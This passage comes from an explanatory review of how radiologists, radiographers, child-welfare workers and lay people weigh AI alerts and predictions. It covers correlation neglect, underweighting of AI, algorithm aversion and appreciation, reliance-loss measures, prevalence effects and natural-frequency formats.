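Her judgement is independent of the system's if, among harmless scans, she is no more likely to suspect those it has flagged than the rest, and the same holds among scans with tumours. This is a strong assumption, because she and the system are using the same image. At the extreme, she has noticed only the shadow that triggered the flag. Her suspicion then adds no evidence, and the probability of a tumour stays at the 15% implied by the flag alone. If she multiplies the odds by 6 anyway, she will believe it is 52%. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source or an error. Detectives in Detroit made it when they treated a line-up as confirmation of Robert Williams's face-recognition match.

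Giving the flag too little weight has the opposite effect. Because odds multiply, weight is measured on a logarithmic scale, and giving a flag half its proper weight turns a factor of 18 into its square root, about 4.2. A radiologist who does this but still counts her own look as independent will arrive at about 20%. That is far too low if the evidence is independent, but if she and the machine saw the same shadow, her two mistakes partly cancel and she ends up close to the correct 15%. Persuading her to give the flag its full weight without telling her about the overlap would then move her from 20% to 52%.

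### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The most detailed evidence for both mistakes comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), which first circulated in 2023 and was revised in August 2026. In the study, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. They worked in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI lacked.

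For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate its probability, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI's output was also a probability, so the researchers could measure how far the radiologists moved towards the AI's estimate. Yes-or-no diagnoses would have shown a change only when a radiologist switched from one answer to the other.

The radiologists followed one of three schedules. The largest group, of 159, read each patient's case only once. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it.

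The main analysis covers two findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to assess every patient. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those specialists.

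By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better to copy it. When they could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but they got no more accurate. With the X-ray alone, their probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the specialists' verdict (counted as 0 or 1). Adding the AI's predictions increased that error by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from no change. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%, a small gain that shows the radiologists could use extra information.

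The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a finding a probability close to zero, and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. The AI also helped when they had been unsure and hurt when they had been confident that a finding was absent. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly might do worse with the AI on a particular patient through bad luck, but not on average across a class of predictions, because they could always ignore those predictions.

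### The two weights in the radiologists' judgements

To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues adapted a formula that the economist David Grether had used to study errors in probability judgements:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

The *own odds* are those the radiologist reaches without the AI, so they already include the base rate. The *AI's likelihood ratio* is how much more often the AI gives that prediction to patients who have the finding than to patients who don't. The weight d is how much the radiologist uses their own odds, and b is how much they use the AI's likelihood ratio. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem gives both a weight of 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. They call the reverse automation bias.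 This is a narrower use of the term than in earlier sections because it doesn't depend on whether the person looked at the evidence.

The formula also has to specify which likelihood ratio the radiologist uses, because the correct one depends on what she has already seen. In the example with a single shadow, her own look puts the odds at 6 to 99, and the correct final odds are 18 to 99, so the flag should only triple her odds. If she neglects the correlation, she multiplies her odds by the full 18.

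Agarwal and colleagues fitted several versions of the formula to the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. The best-fitting version included correlation neglect, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. At a weight of 0.26, evidence that ought to multiply the odds by 18 multiplies them by only about 2.1. An earlier revision of the paper, from November 2025, used a different machine-learning method to estimate a perfect reasoner's conclusions, and its weights were almost the same (0.26 and 0.87).

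Putting these weights into the tumour example gives 15%. That happens to be right if the radiologist saw the same shadow, but it is much too low if her evidence was independent. The calculation is only an illustration, because the findings in the experiment were present in about 15% of cases, not 1% as in the example.

Underweighting alone can't explain the results. A radiologist who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so any decision she changes is one that a perfect reasoner would have changed too. Correlation neglect can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, she thinks one of them is 50% likely to have it, and the AI's probability is 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, she will go above 50% if she treats it as independent evidence. But if the AI's probability already reflects everything she saw, she should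 come down to 30%. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own on average, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered theirs.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' assessments by what correlation neglect should do to them, and compared the errors with and without AI:

| Expected effect of correlation neglect | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
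|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares of the assessments, raise error by about 0.002 overall. So large gains on a quarter of the assessments seem to have offset smaller losses on the rest, leaving no average effect.

Radiologists did revise their probabilities downwards when the AI gave a finding a probability near zero. The rival explanation, that they revise only upwards because they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis, therefore can't fully account for their behaviour.

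The size of the underweighting is less certain than its direction. In a version of the formula without correlation neglect, b was 0.53, twice as high. The result also depends a good deal on treating the specialists' verdicts as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues used the consensus of the other radiologists in the experiment instead, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of radiologists. If the AI was no more accurate than that, giving it modest weight was more reasonable than the main analysis suggests. But the specialists are probably the better judges, and radiologists did worse with middling AI predictions under the alternative standards too.

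### Judging your own reliability

The radiologists underweighted the AI even though they didn't think it was bad. They had read about its performance and looked at 50 examples of its output before they started, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey at the end. They may instead have been overconfident in their own judgement. A later fact-checking experiment supports this explanation, because it traces under-response to such overconfidence.

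To weigh two sources correctly, people need to know how reliable each one is. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) used data on the same 227 radiologists to test whether people who know their own reliability gain more from AI. He compared each radiologist's average confidence without AI with the share of their unaided diagnoses that matched the specialists'. Across 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about 0.49 points more from AI.

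That is a large difference relative to the average gain, but the evidence for it is fragile. With a more demanding measure of calibration, the result could have been due to chance. The main measure also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. When Martin separated them, more overconfident radiologists seemed to gain less, but that too could have been chance. But the study does extend an earlier experiment by Martin and others, in which lay people judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21. Those with better-calibrated confidence also benefited more from AI in that experiment.

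### Aversion to algorithms

Psychologists had found that people reject good predictions long before this experiment. In the studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, using information from the students' applications. Beforehand, some participants saw a statistical model's forecasts, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's.

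People who had seen the model perform were less willing to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, and called this *algorithm aversion*.

Losing some confidence after a mistake is sensible, and a machine's mistake can justify a stronger reaction. A program given the same input will usually make the same error again, whereas a person may just have been tired. But that doesn't justify choosing the less accurate forecaster. The choice should depend on which forecaster makes fewer or smaller errors, and these participants had seen evidence about this from both.

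A later paper by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cites a survey of 240 firms in which many didn't use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. Well-run firms may be both better at forecasting and quicker to adopt algorithms, so the survey doesn't show how much aversion to algorithms worsened the other firms' forecasts.

Algorithm aversion could be especially damaging for alerts about rare events, because even an excellent system will make many visible mistakes. But it is hard to distinguish from a sensible cry-wolf effect. To show aversion, an experimenter would have to compare how people respond to a machine and to a human colleague with the same number of false alarms and the same PPV. If people ignored the machine more, PPV couldn't explain the difference.

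### Appreciation of algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reported the opposite tendency. In their experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The tasks included a judgement about a photograph and forecasts of songs' popularity and of whether two people would find each other attractive. Lay people followed the advice more closely when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

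In the photograph task, participants guessed a person's weight. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

This is consistent with the finding that radiologists underweight AI, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Logg and colleagues compared the weight people gave to an algorithm's advice with the weight they gave to a person's, while Agarwal and colleagues compared the weight people gave to AI with the weight they should have given it. If someone's guess and the advice are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best answer is halfway between them, and it is closer to the advice if the advice is more accurate. People who move 45% of the way towards advice at least as accurate as their own guess can therefore give an algorithm more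 weight than they would give a person and still give it too little.

The appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own instead of another person's. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate. The radiologists were also professionals weighing a machine's opinion against their own, so on this evidence one would expect them to underweight it.

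### Why some experiments find aversion and others appreciation

One important difference is whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had watched the model perform. The participants who guessed a person's weight had not seen the algorithm's errors, and may have trusted it because they assumed algorithms are good with numbers.

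People's willingness to use algorithms also depends on the task. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out that over a billion people use Google Maps, but that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions and hesitate to use them for tasks that seem subjective. In the experiments behind the medical finding, by Longoni and colleagues, people preferred a human to an AI with an equally good record, but preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. This is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of machines, and it suggests that people can take a stated track record into account when they are shown the comparison.

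The way researchers measure reliance may also contribute. When people must choose between a model and a human, a slight preference for the human looks like complete rejection of the model. If they could revise an estimate instead, people with the same preference might still move a good part of the way towards the model's answer.

### What happens after years of use

Most of these experiments last hours or weeks, but a hospital may use the same system for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system as they read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Between 2019 and 2022, the hospitals introduced an AI system that flagged suspected clots.

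The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the AI did not flag a scan, they disagreed with it 2% to 3% of the time throughout. Under a simple version of algorithm aversion, rejections would have risen, because a year of use gives people many chances to see a system make mistakes. But it also lets them see many flags turn out to be right, and the software's interface improved over the period.

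It isn't clear that the radiologists were using the AI better when they rejected fewer flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the change could reflect learning or automation bias. They cite pooled results in which similar systems flagged 88% of scans with a clot and 14% of scans without one. Assuming 15% of the scans showed a clot, only 53% of such a system's flags would be right, and radiologists who accepted 88% of flags would be accepting many false ones. The hospitals' system may have been much more accurate, but the study had no independent diagnosis of every scan to check it against.

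The differences between radiologists are stronger evidence of misweighing. After five years with the system, some still rejected half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some radiologists must have been giving the AI too much or too little weight.

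## Do people trust alerts too much or too little?

The four explanations differ on which mistake people mostly make. If people neglect base rates or stop checking, they are likely to accept too many false alerts, but if they give the machine's evidence too little weight, they are likely to reject too many true ones. If they are responding sensibly to poor alarms, many of their apparent mistakes are reasonable decisions.

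Counting how many alerts people accept doesn't show whether they trust alerts too much or too little. Suppose 60 of 100 alerts are true, and two readers each accept 80. One can recognise some of the false alerts. She accepts all 60 true alerts and 20 false ones, and rejects the other 20 false ones, so she judges 80 alerts correctly. The other reader accepts 80 at random. On average, he accepts 48 true alerts and rejects 8 false ones, so he judges 56 correctly, slightly fewer than the 60 he would get right by accepting every alert.

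### Accepting too many, or accepting the wrong ones

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to separate these two problems. They measure reliance only where the person's own judgement differs from the machine's, because when they agree, nobody can tell which one the person followed. The reliance level is the share of these disagreements in which the person goes with the machine.

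They then imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's judgement and the machine's. They calculate the best score this decision-maker could get, and the best score they could get if they had to side with the machine exactly as often as the person did. This gives two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = best possible score − best possible score at the person's reliance level

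discrimination loss = best possible score at that level − the person's actual score

(Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two judgements, so that they can compare experiments.)

Suppose the two readers would have dismissed all 100 cases on their own, so every alert is a disagreement. Suppose also that 20 of the false alerts look plainly harmless on inspection, and the other 80 alerts, 60 of them true, all look equally suspicious. The best anyone can do is accept those 80 and dismiss the other 20.

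| Reader | Accepted | Right | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 80 suspicious alerts | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 80 | 56 | 80 | 0 | 24 |
| Accepts 60 of the suspicious alerts | 60 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

The reader who accepts 60 alerts relies on the system too little, even though exactly 60 are true. Each suspicious alert is 75% likely to be true and she can't tell the true ones from the false ones, so she should accept them all. Persuading her to trust the system more could lead to 10 more right decisions. Persuading the man who accepts alerts at random could lead to only 4 more, because his problem is choosing the wrong alerts.

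Under the usual definitions, a person can seem to both over-rely and under-rely on alerts. The man who accepts at random accepts 32 false alerts and rejects 12 true ones, so he seems to over-rely. But he would make fewer mistakes if he accepted every alert, so he also seems to under-rely. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers often run into this contradiction when people using an AI do worse than the AI alone.

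Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as good as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people did accept the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from misjudging which answers to accept.

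The size of that discrimination loss is uncertain. No two questions were alike, so the researchers worked out the ideal choices from the experiment's own results. This in effect gave the rational decision-maker the answers in advance, which no real person could match. However, they got the same overall result when they grouped similar cases together, which sets a more realistic standard.

### Radiographers with a poor AI

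Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first judged each image without the AI's help. They then saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

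| Group | AI right: accuracy before | After | AI wrong: accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 49.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% |

Overall, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. The gain from correct advice was statistically significant, but the researchers didn't report a significant loss from wrong advice, so the apparent difference between students and radiographers could be due to chance.

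If these effects didn't vary with the AI's accuracy, its advice would help on balance as long as it was right more than 26% of the time. For students, the threshold would be about 42%.

The study also shows why counting the AI mistakes that people accepted exaggerates the harm. The diagnosis was yes or no, so anyone who gave a wrong answer after wrong advice had agreed with the AI. With all 21 examinations weighted equally, about 18 of every 100 answers were mistakes of this kind. But about 16 would have been wrong in those examinations anyway, so the advice added only about two. People rejected a correct diagnosis in about 21 of every 100 answers.

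By that count, their main error was rejecting good advice. But they had reason to doubt an AI this poor, since someone who answered "nothing wrong" every time would also have got 12 of the 21 examinations right. Participants seem to have noticed the AI's weakness, because both groups' average trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Over 40% of them did the study on a phone, which may have made the images harder to judge than they would be at work.

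### Child-welfare workers with the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculated a risk score from 1 to 20 using public records. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the case for "mandatory" investigation, and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

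The county later discovered that a software fault had made some scores wrong, mainly because database searches had wrongly returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how people responded to accidental errors in decisions with real consequences.

Workers often made the right decision despite a score that was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, but about 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, because the county offered the family services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

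These workers had good evidence of their own. They had heard the call and could look up the records behind the score, including the values that the fault had replaced with zeros. Many had also done the job before the tool existed. A radiologist who has only the image that the AI analysed has much less to check its output against.

But the workers did take the tool into account. In a follow-up study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that after the tool was introduced, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for cases that merited a mandatory flag and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest. The share of investigations that led to services or reopened an earlier case rose from 25% to 33%.

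The fault removed the flag from 1,958 of the 2,849 cases that should have had one. Workers investigated these unflagged cases about as often as those where the flag appeared. However, most of the unflagged cases still had fairly high scores, so the workers weren't relying entirely on their own evidence.

The evidence on wrongly added flags is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of all cases flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those with a wrong flag. That difference could easily be chance, because wrong flags were rare. The follow-up found only 41, even with about twice as many cases. It also compared wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged ones. Workers seemed to investigate the flagged cases more often, though fewer of those investigations led to services. Both findings could be true if workers spotted some wrong flags but other wrong flags still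 swayed them. Some workers may also have gone along with a flag to avoid asking a supervisor.

Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the fault didn't affect cases at random. Families whose scores were too low may have been at greater risk than other families with the same correct score, and workers may have heard signs of this on the phone. So the two papers show that workers didn't follow the scores blindly, but they don't show how often workers would catch random errors.

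### Combining the experiments

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed experiments on earlier decision-support systems, mainly in medicine, and found that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone would get 30% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 38%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites another study of a diagnostic system, in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. These effects are much smaller than the 60-percentage-point gap that Dratsch and colleagues found among inexperienced readers of mammograms, but their experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice.

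A more recent review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments on different tasks to test whether people and AI together do better than either alone. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments that they describe used an AI with 73% accuracy for two different tasks:

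| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the bird-watchers gained from the AI's help because they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which the hotel-review readers couldn't do.

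The hotel-review readers would have scored 73% by accepting every answer from the AI. They scored 69%, so for every 100 reviews they rejected four more right answers than wrong ones. In that sense they trusted the AI too little. But we can't tell from the overall score whether they rejected only a few answers, nearly all of them right, or many right answers and almost as many wrong ones.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update by the same researchers, covers generative AI. AI agents searched for experiments and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so errors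 by the agents could have affected the numbers. Still, the pattern was the same as in the 2024 review, which included hardly any of these experiments.

These reviews are good evidence that people with the final say often fail to get the full benefit of a machine that outperforms them. They are weaker evidence about alerts because they cover many other tasks, including writing.

### Why experiments give different answers

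Whether people seem to trust advice too much or too little can depend on how much wrong advice researchers include in the experiment. For example, a person might follow 80% of wrong advice and reject 20% of right advice. If 30% of the advice is wrong, then in 100 cases she makes 24 mistakes by following wrong advice and 14 by rejecting right advice. If only 5% is wrong, she makes 4 mistakes by following wrong advice and 19 by rejecting right advice. The first experiment would seem to show over-reliance and the second under-reliance, even though she behaved the same way in both.

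Counting people's mistakes can be particularly misleading when alerts are about rare events. At a base rate of 1%, the system with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate produces 90 true alerts and 495 false ones per 10,000 cases. Someone who accepted half of the alerts at random would accept about 248 false ones and reject 45 true ones. Accepting false alerts is by far the more common mistake, but if a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless action, rejecting true alerts does more than three times as much harm.

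Experiments also differ in whether people make a judgement before they see the advice. If they do, researchers can count how often advice changes a wrong answer to a right one, and how often people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes such measures.

But asking people for a first answer may also change what they do, by making them reluctant to abandon it. Rainey and colleagues asked for one and found only a small loss from wrong advice, though their study differed in many other ways from the mammography experiment. An online experiment compared the two orders directly, asking people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. It found no clear difference in accuracy between people who gave their own prediction first and people who saw the AI's straight away. Guo and colleagues reanalysed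 that experiment too, and cautioned that the two groups didn't have the same room to improve. So the order of advice may explain some of the disagreement, but there is little proof that it does.

Expertise may affect how well people tell right advice from wrong more than it affects how much advice they accept. The student radiographers said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the qualified radiographers. Yet the qualified radiographers gained slightly more from right advice and lost less from wrong advice.

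### When real cases are rare

Most of these experiments also included a far higher proportion of real cases than people would see at work. Almost half of the X-ray examinations in Rainey and colleagues' study showed an abnormality, whereas in breast screening fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among pictures of other objects, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

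Later experiments by Wolfe and others suggested that people had mostly become less willing to report a target, and not much worse at telling targets from other objects. In signal detection theory, this is a higher response criterion with about the same sensitivity.

Raising the criterion is sensible when real cases are rare, but how far depends on how bad a miss is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best value of β is the odds that a case is harmless, which is 1 when half the cases are real and 99 when 1% are. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best value when 1% of cases are real is about 5. People who raise their criterion much further than that will miss too many real cases.

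The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening practice. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same mammograms as a separate set in which half had cancer. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found no significant prevalence effect among radiologists, but it measured the AUC, which doesn't change when radiologists only become more or less willing to report cancer.

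These results seem to contradict base-rate neglect, but they fit Koehler's point that people use base rates more when they have learned them from experience. Someone who overestimates the PPV in a questionnaire might therefore still dismiss too many alerts at work.

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Melina Kunar and colleagues tested whether computer-aided detection helps people without medical training find rare cancers. The system marked suspicious areas on some of the mammograms. Correct marks helped people find cancers, but people missed more cancers when the system failed to mark them and gave more false alarms when it marked the wrong place. In *The Optimal Use of Computer Aided Detection to Find Low Prevalence Cancers* (2022), Kunar replaced the marks with a written message beside the image, and people still relied on the message too much.

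People can therefore still rely too much on the system when targets are rare. But these participants were not trained readers, who have more evidence of their own to weigh against the computer's. For professionals, the prevalence effect makes it risky to apply results from experiments with many real cases to screening, where real cases are rare. Radiologists who miss more cancers on their own have more to gain from correct alerts, but they may also dismiss more of those alerts and be too ready to assume a scan is clear when the system flags nothing.

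### An experiment that could settle it

Current evidence suggests that people trust alerts both too much and too little. It is often more useful to ask how well they tell good advice from bad, but the evidence for putting that question first is still limited. It comes mainly from Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law-school questions, with some support from the studies of radiographers and child-welfare workers. None of these studies tested how professionals respond to alerts about something very rare.

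A decisive experiment would have professionals do their normal work at its normal base rate, using a real system that made its own mistakes. Researchers would randomly assign cases to be read with or without the system, then follow up every case, flagged or not, to find out which were real. For comparison, the same professionals would read a set in which half the cases were real. The researchers would agree beforehand how bad a miss was compared with a needless action, then calculate the reliance loss and the discrimination loss separately for cases the system flagged and cases it didn't.

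They would also need to vary a few things one at a time, because the four explanations predict different results:

- If people neglect base rates, changing only the stated prevalence should barely affect how many alerts they accept.
- If they stop checking, they should look at less evidence when they have the system, and do worse than unaided readers on the cases it gets wrong.
- If they respond sensibly, the share of alerts they accept should follow the PPV and the costs of each mistake, and their reliance loss should be small.
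- If they misweigh evidence, they should have a large discrimination loss even when they have looked at everything.

The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. At a base rate of 1%, a system with a 90% hit rate leaves only 10 real cases unflagged in every 10,000, so collecting 200 unflagged real cases would take about 200,000 cases. Researchers could insert known real cases among the others, as Evans and colleagues did, but adding 100 to 10,000 would roughly double the base rate. They would have to spread the additions over many months to keep real cases as rare as they normally are.

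## Does telling people the odds improve their judgement?

The most direct way to help people judge alerts better is to tell them how likely the alerts are to be real. Psychologists first tried presenting the same statistics in a form people find easier to use.

### Counting cases instead of quoting percentages

The example system flags 90 of 100 real cases and 495 of 9,900 harmless ones. To find out how many of the flagged cases are real, you add 90 and 495 and answer "90 out of 585". Psychologists call these counts *natural frequencies*, because you would get them by tallying cases as they came in. With the same information in percentages (1%, 90% and 5%), you need a subtraction, two multiplications, an addition and a division.

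The counts are easier to use because they already contain the base rate, which some whole-number formats leave out. A supplier could easily write in a leaflet that "the system flags 900 of every 1,000 real cases and 50 of every 1,000 harmless ones." Someone who adds 900 and 50 to get 950 flags will conclude that about 95% of flags are real, which is the answer people get when they ignore the base rate completely.

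In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested people on problems like the one about mammograms. The share of correct answers rose from 16% when the problems used percentages to 46% when they used counts, known as natural frequencies. Two reviews, *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015) and *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, single out natural frequencies among the ways to help people with such problems.

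Later studies found much lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs combined 35 of them in a 2017 meta-analysis. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, on average, 4% of people solved the problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. About three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies.

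Weber and colleagues asked people to write down their calculations and found that many had converted the counts into percentages. In one of their problems, 10 people in a population of 100,000 are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the others, so 10 of the 200 people with marks are addicted. Someone who starts by converting 190 out of 99,990 into 0.19% makes the problem hard again. The researchers attribute this habit to schooling, because German pupils spend years learning to solve such problems with probabilities. They compare it to a classic experiment in which people who had learned a complicated way to measure water with jars kept using it when a much simpler one would work.

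Some people also struggle with the remaining arithmetic. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes an experiment in which performance dropped sharply when a problem needed more than one step, even if each step was simple. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave 342 students a questionnaire and found that natural frequencies, which are meant to make the calculation easier, mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

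### Pictures, cards and training

An *icon array* shows the counts as a grid of symbols, one per case, with colours for the real and the flagged ones. A row of 13 symbols with two coloured in would be enough to show what a flag from the example system means, because 90 out of 585 is exactly 2 in 13. Weber and colleagues list icon arrays and tree diagrams among the aids that have improved people's answers, although they note one study of such pictures as an exception. Showing how large each group is may matter. In 2011, Moro and colleagues tested diagrams that showed only how the groups overlapped, and answers didn't significantly improve.

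Pictures and natural frequencies may help people in partly the same way. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier version of the meta-analysis, natural frequencies had a smaller advantage over percentages when both versions of a problem came with a picture, possibly because the picture had already shown people given percentages how the groups compared.

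*Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* found that people gave better answers without any training when they could move cards representing the cases around, even when the problem used probabilities. It also found that using the cards only to make all the groups visible was not enough.

The most impressive figures come from training. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant from the usual percentages, and 87% could after learning to translate percentages into natural frequencies. But the doctors chose from four answers, so about 25% would have been right by guessing, and their scores aren't comparable with those of people who had to produce a number themselves. An experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) suggests that the skill can last. People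 who had learned to use natural frequencies kept up their performance with or without a financial incentive, while those who had learned Bayes' theorem did so only with one.

These studies measured whether people could solve a problem on paper. That skill is useful to a doctor explaining a test to a patient, but a person at a screen has to decide what to do about a particular alert, usually with other evidence available. They also don't need to do the calculation, because anyone who has the figures of 90 and 495 cases can work out the PPV and display it.

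### Which reliability figure helps

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of telling people how reliable a system is. Sixty university students controlled a simulated swarm of drones. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, and also had to report whether any of four photographs from the drones showed a person, who counted as a threat. They could see only the crosshair or the photographs at any one time, and switching took half a second. An automatic detector announced "Danger" when it classified a threat as present and otherwise stayed silent.

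Each trial lasted ten seconds. Participants could earn up to ten points for tracking and up to five for detection, with more points for reporting a threat quickly. They did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one, in varying order. Over its 50 trials, the weaker detector produced 13 hits, 2 misses, 11 false alarms and 24 correct rejections. The stronger one produced 14 hits, 1 miss, 4 false alarms and 31 correct rejections. A threat was present in 30% of trials, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Each participant saw one of these descriptions of the detectors:

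| What participants saw | Weaker detector | Stronger detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% |
| Hit rate and specificity | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% |

The researchers explained the figures, made sure participants could calculate them from an example, and kept them on the screen throughout. Below, "complied" means reporting a threat after an alert without looking at the photographs, and "relied on silence" means neither looking at the photographs nor reporting a threat when there was no alert.

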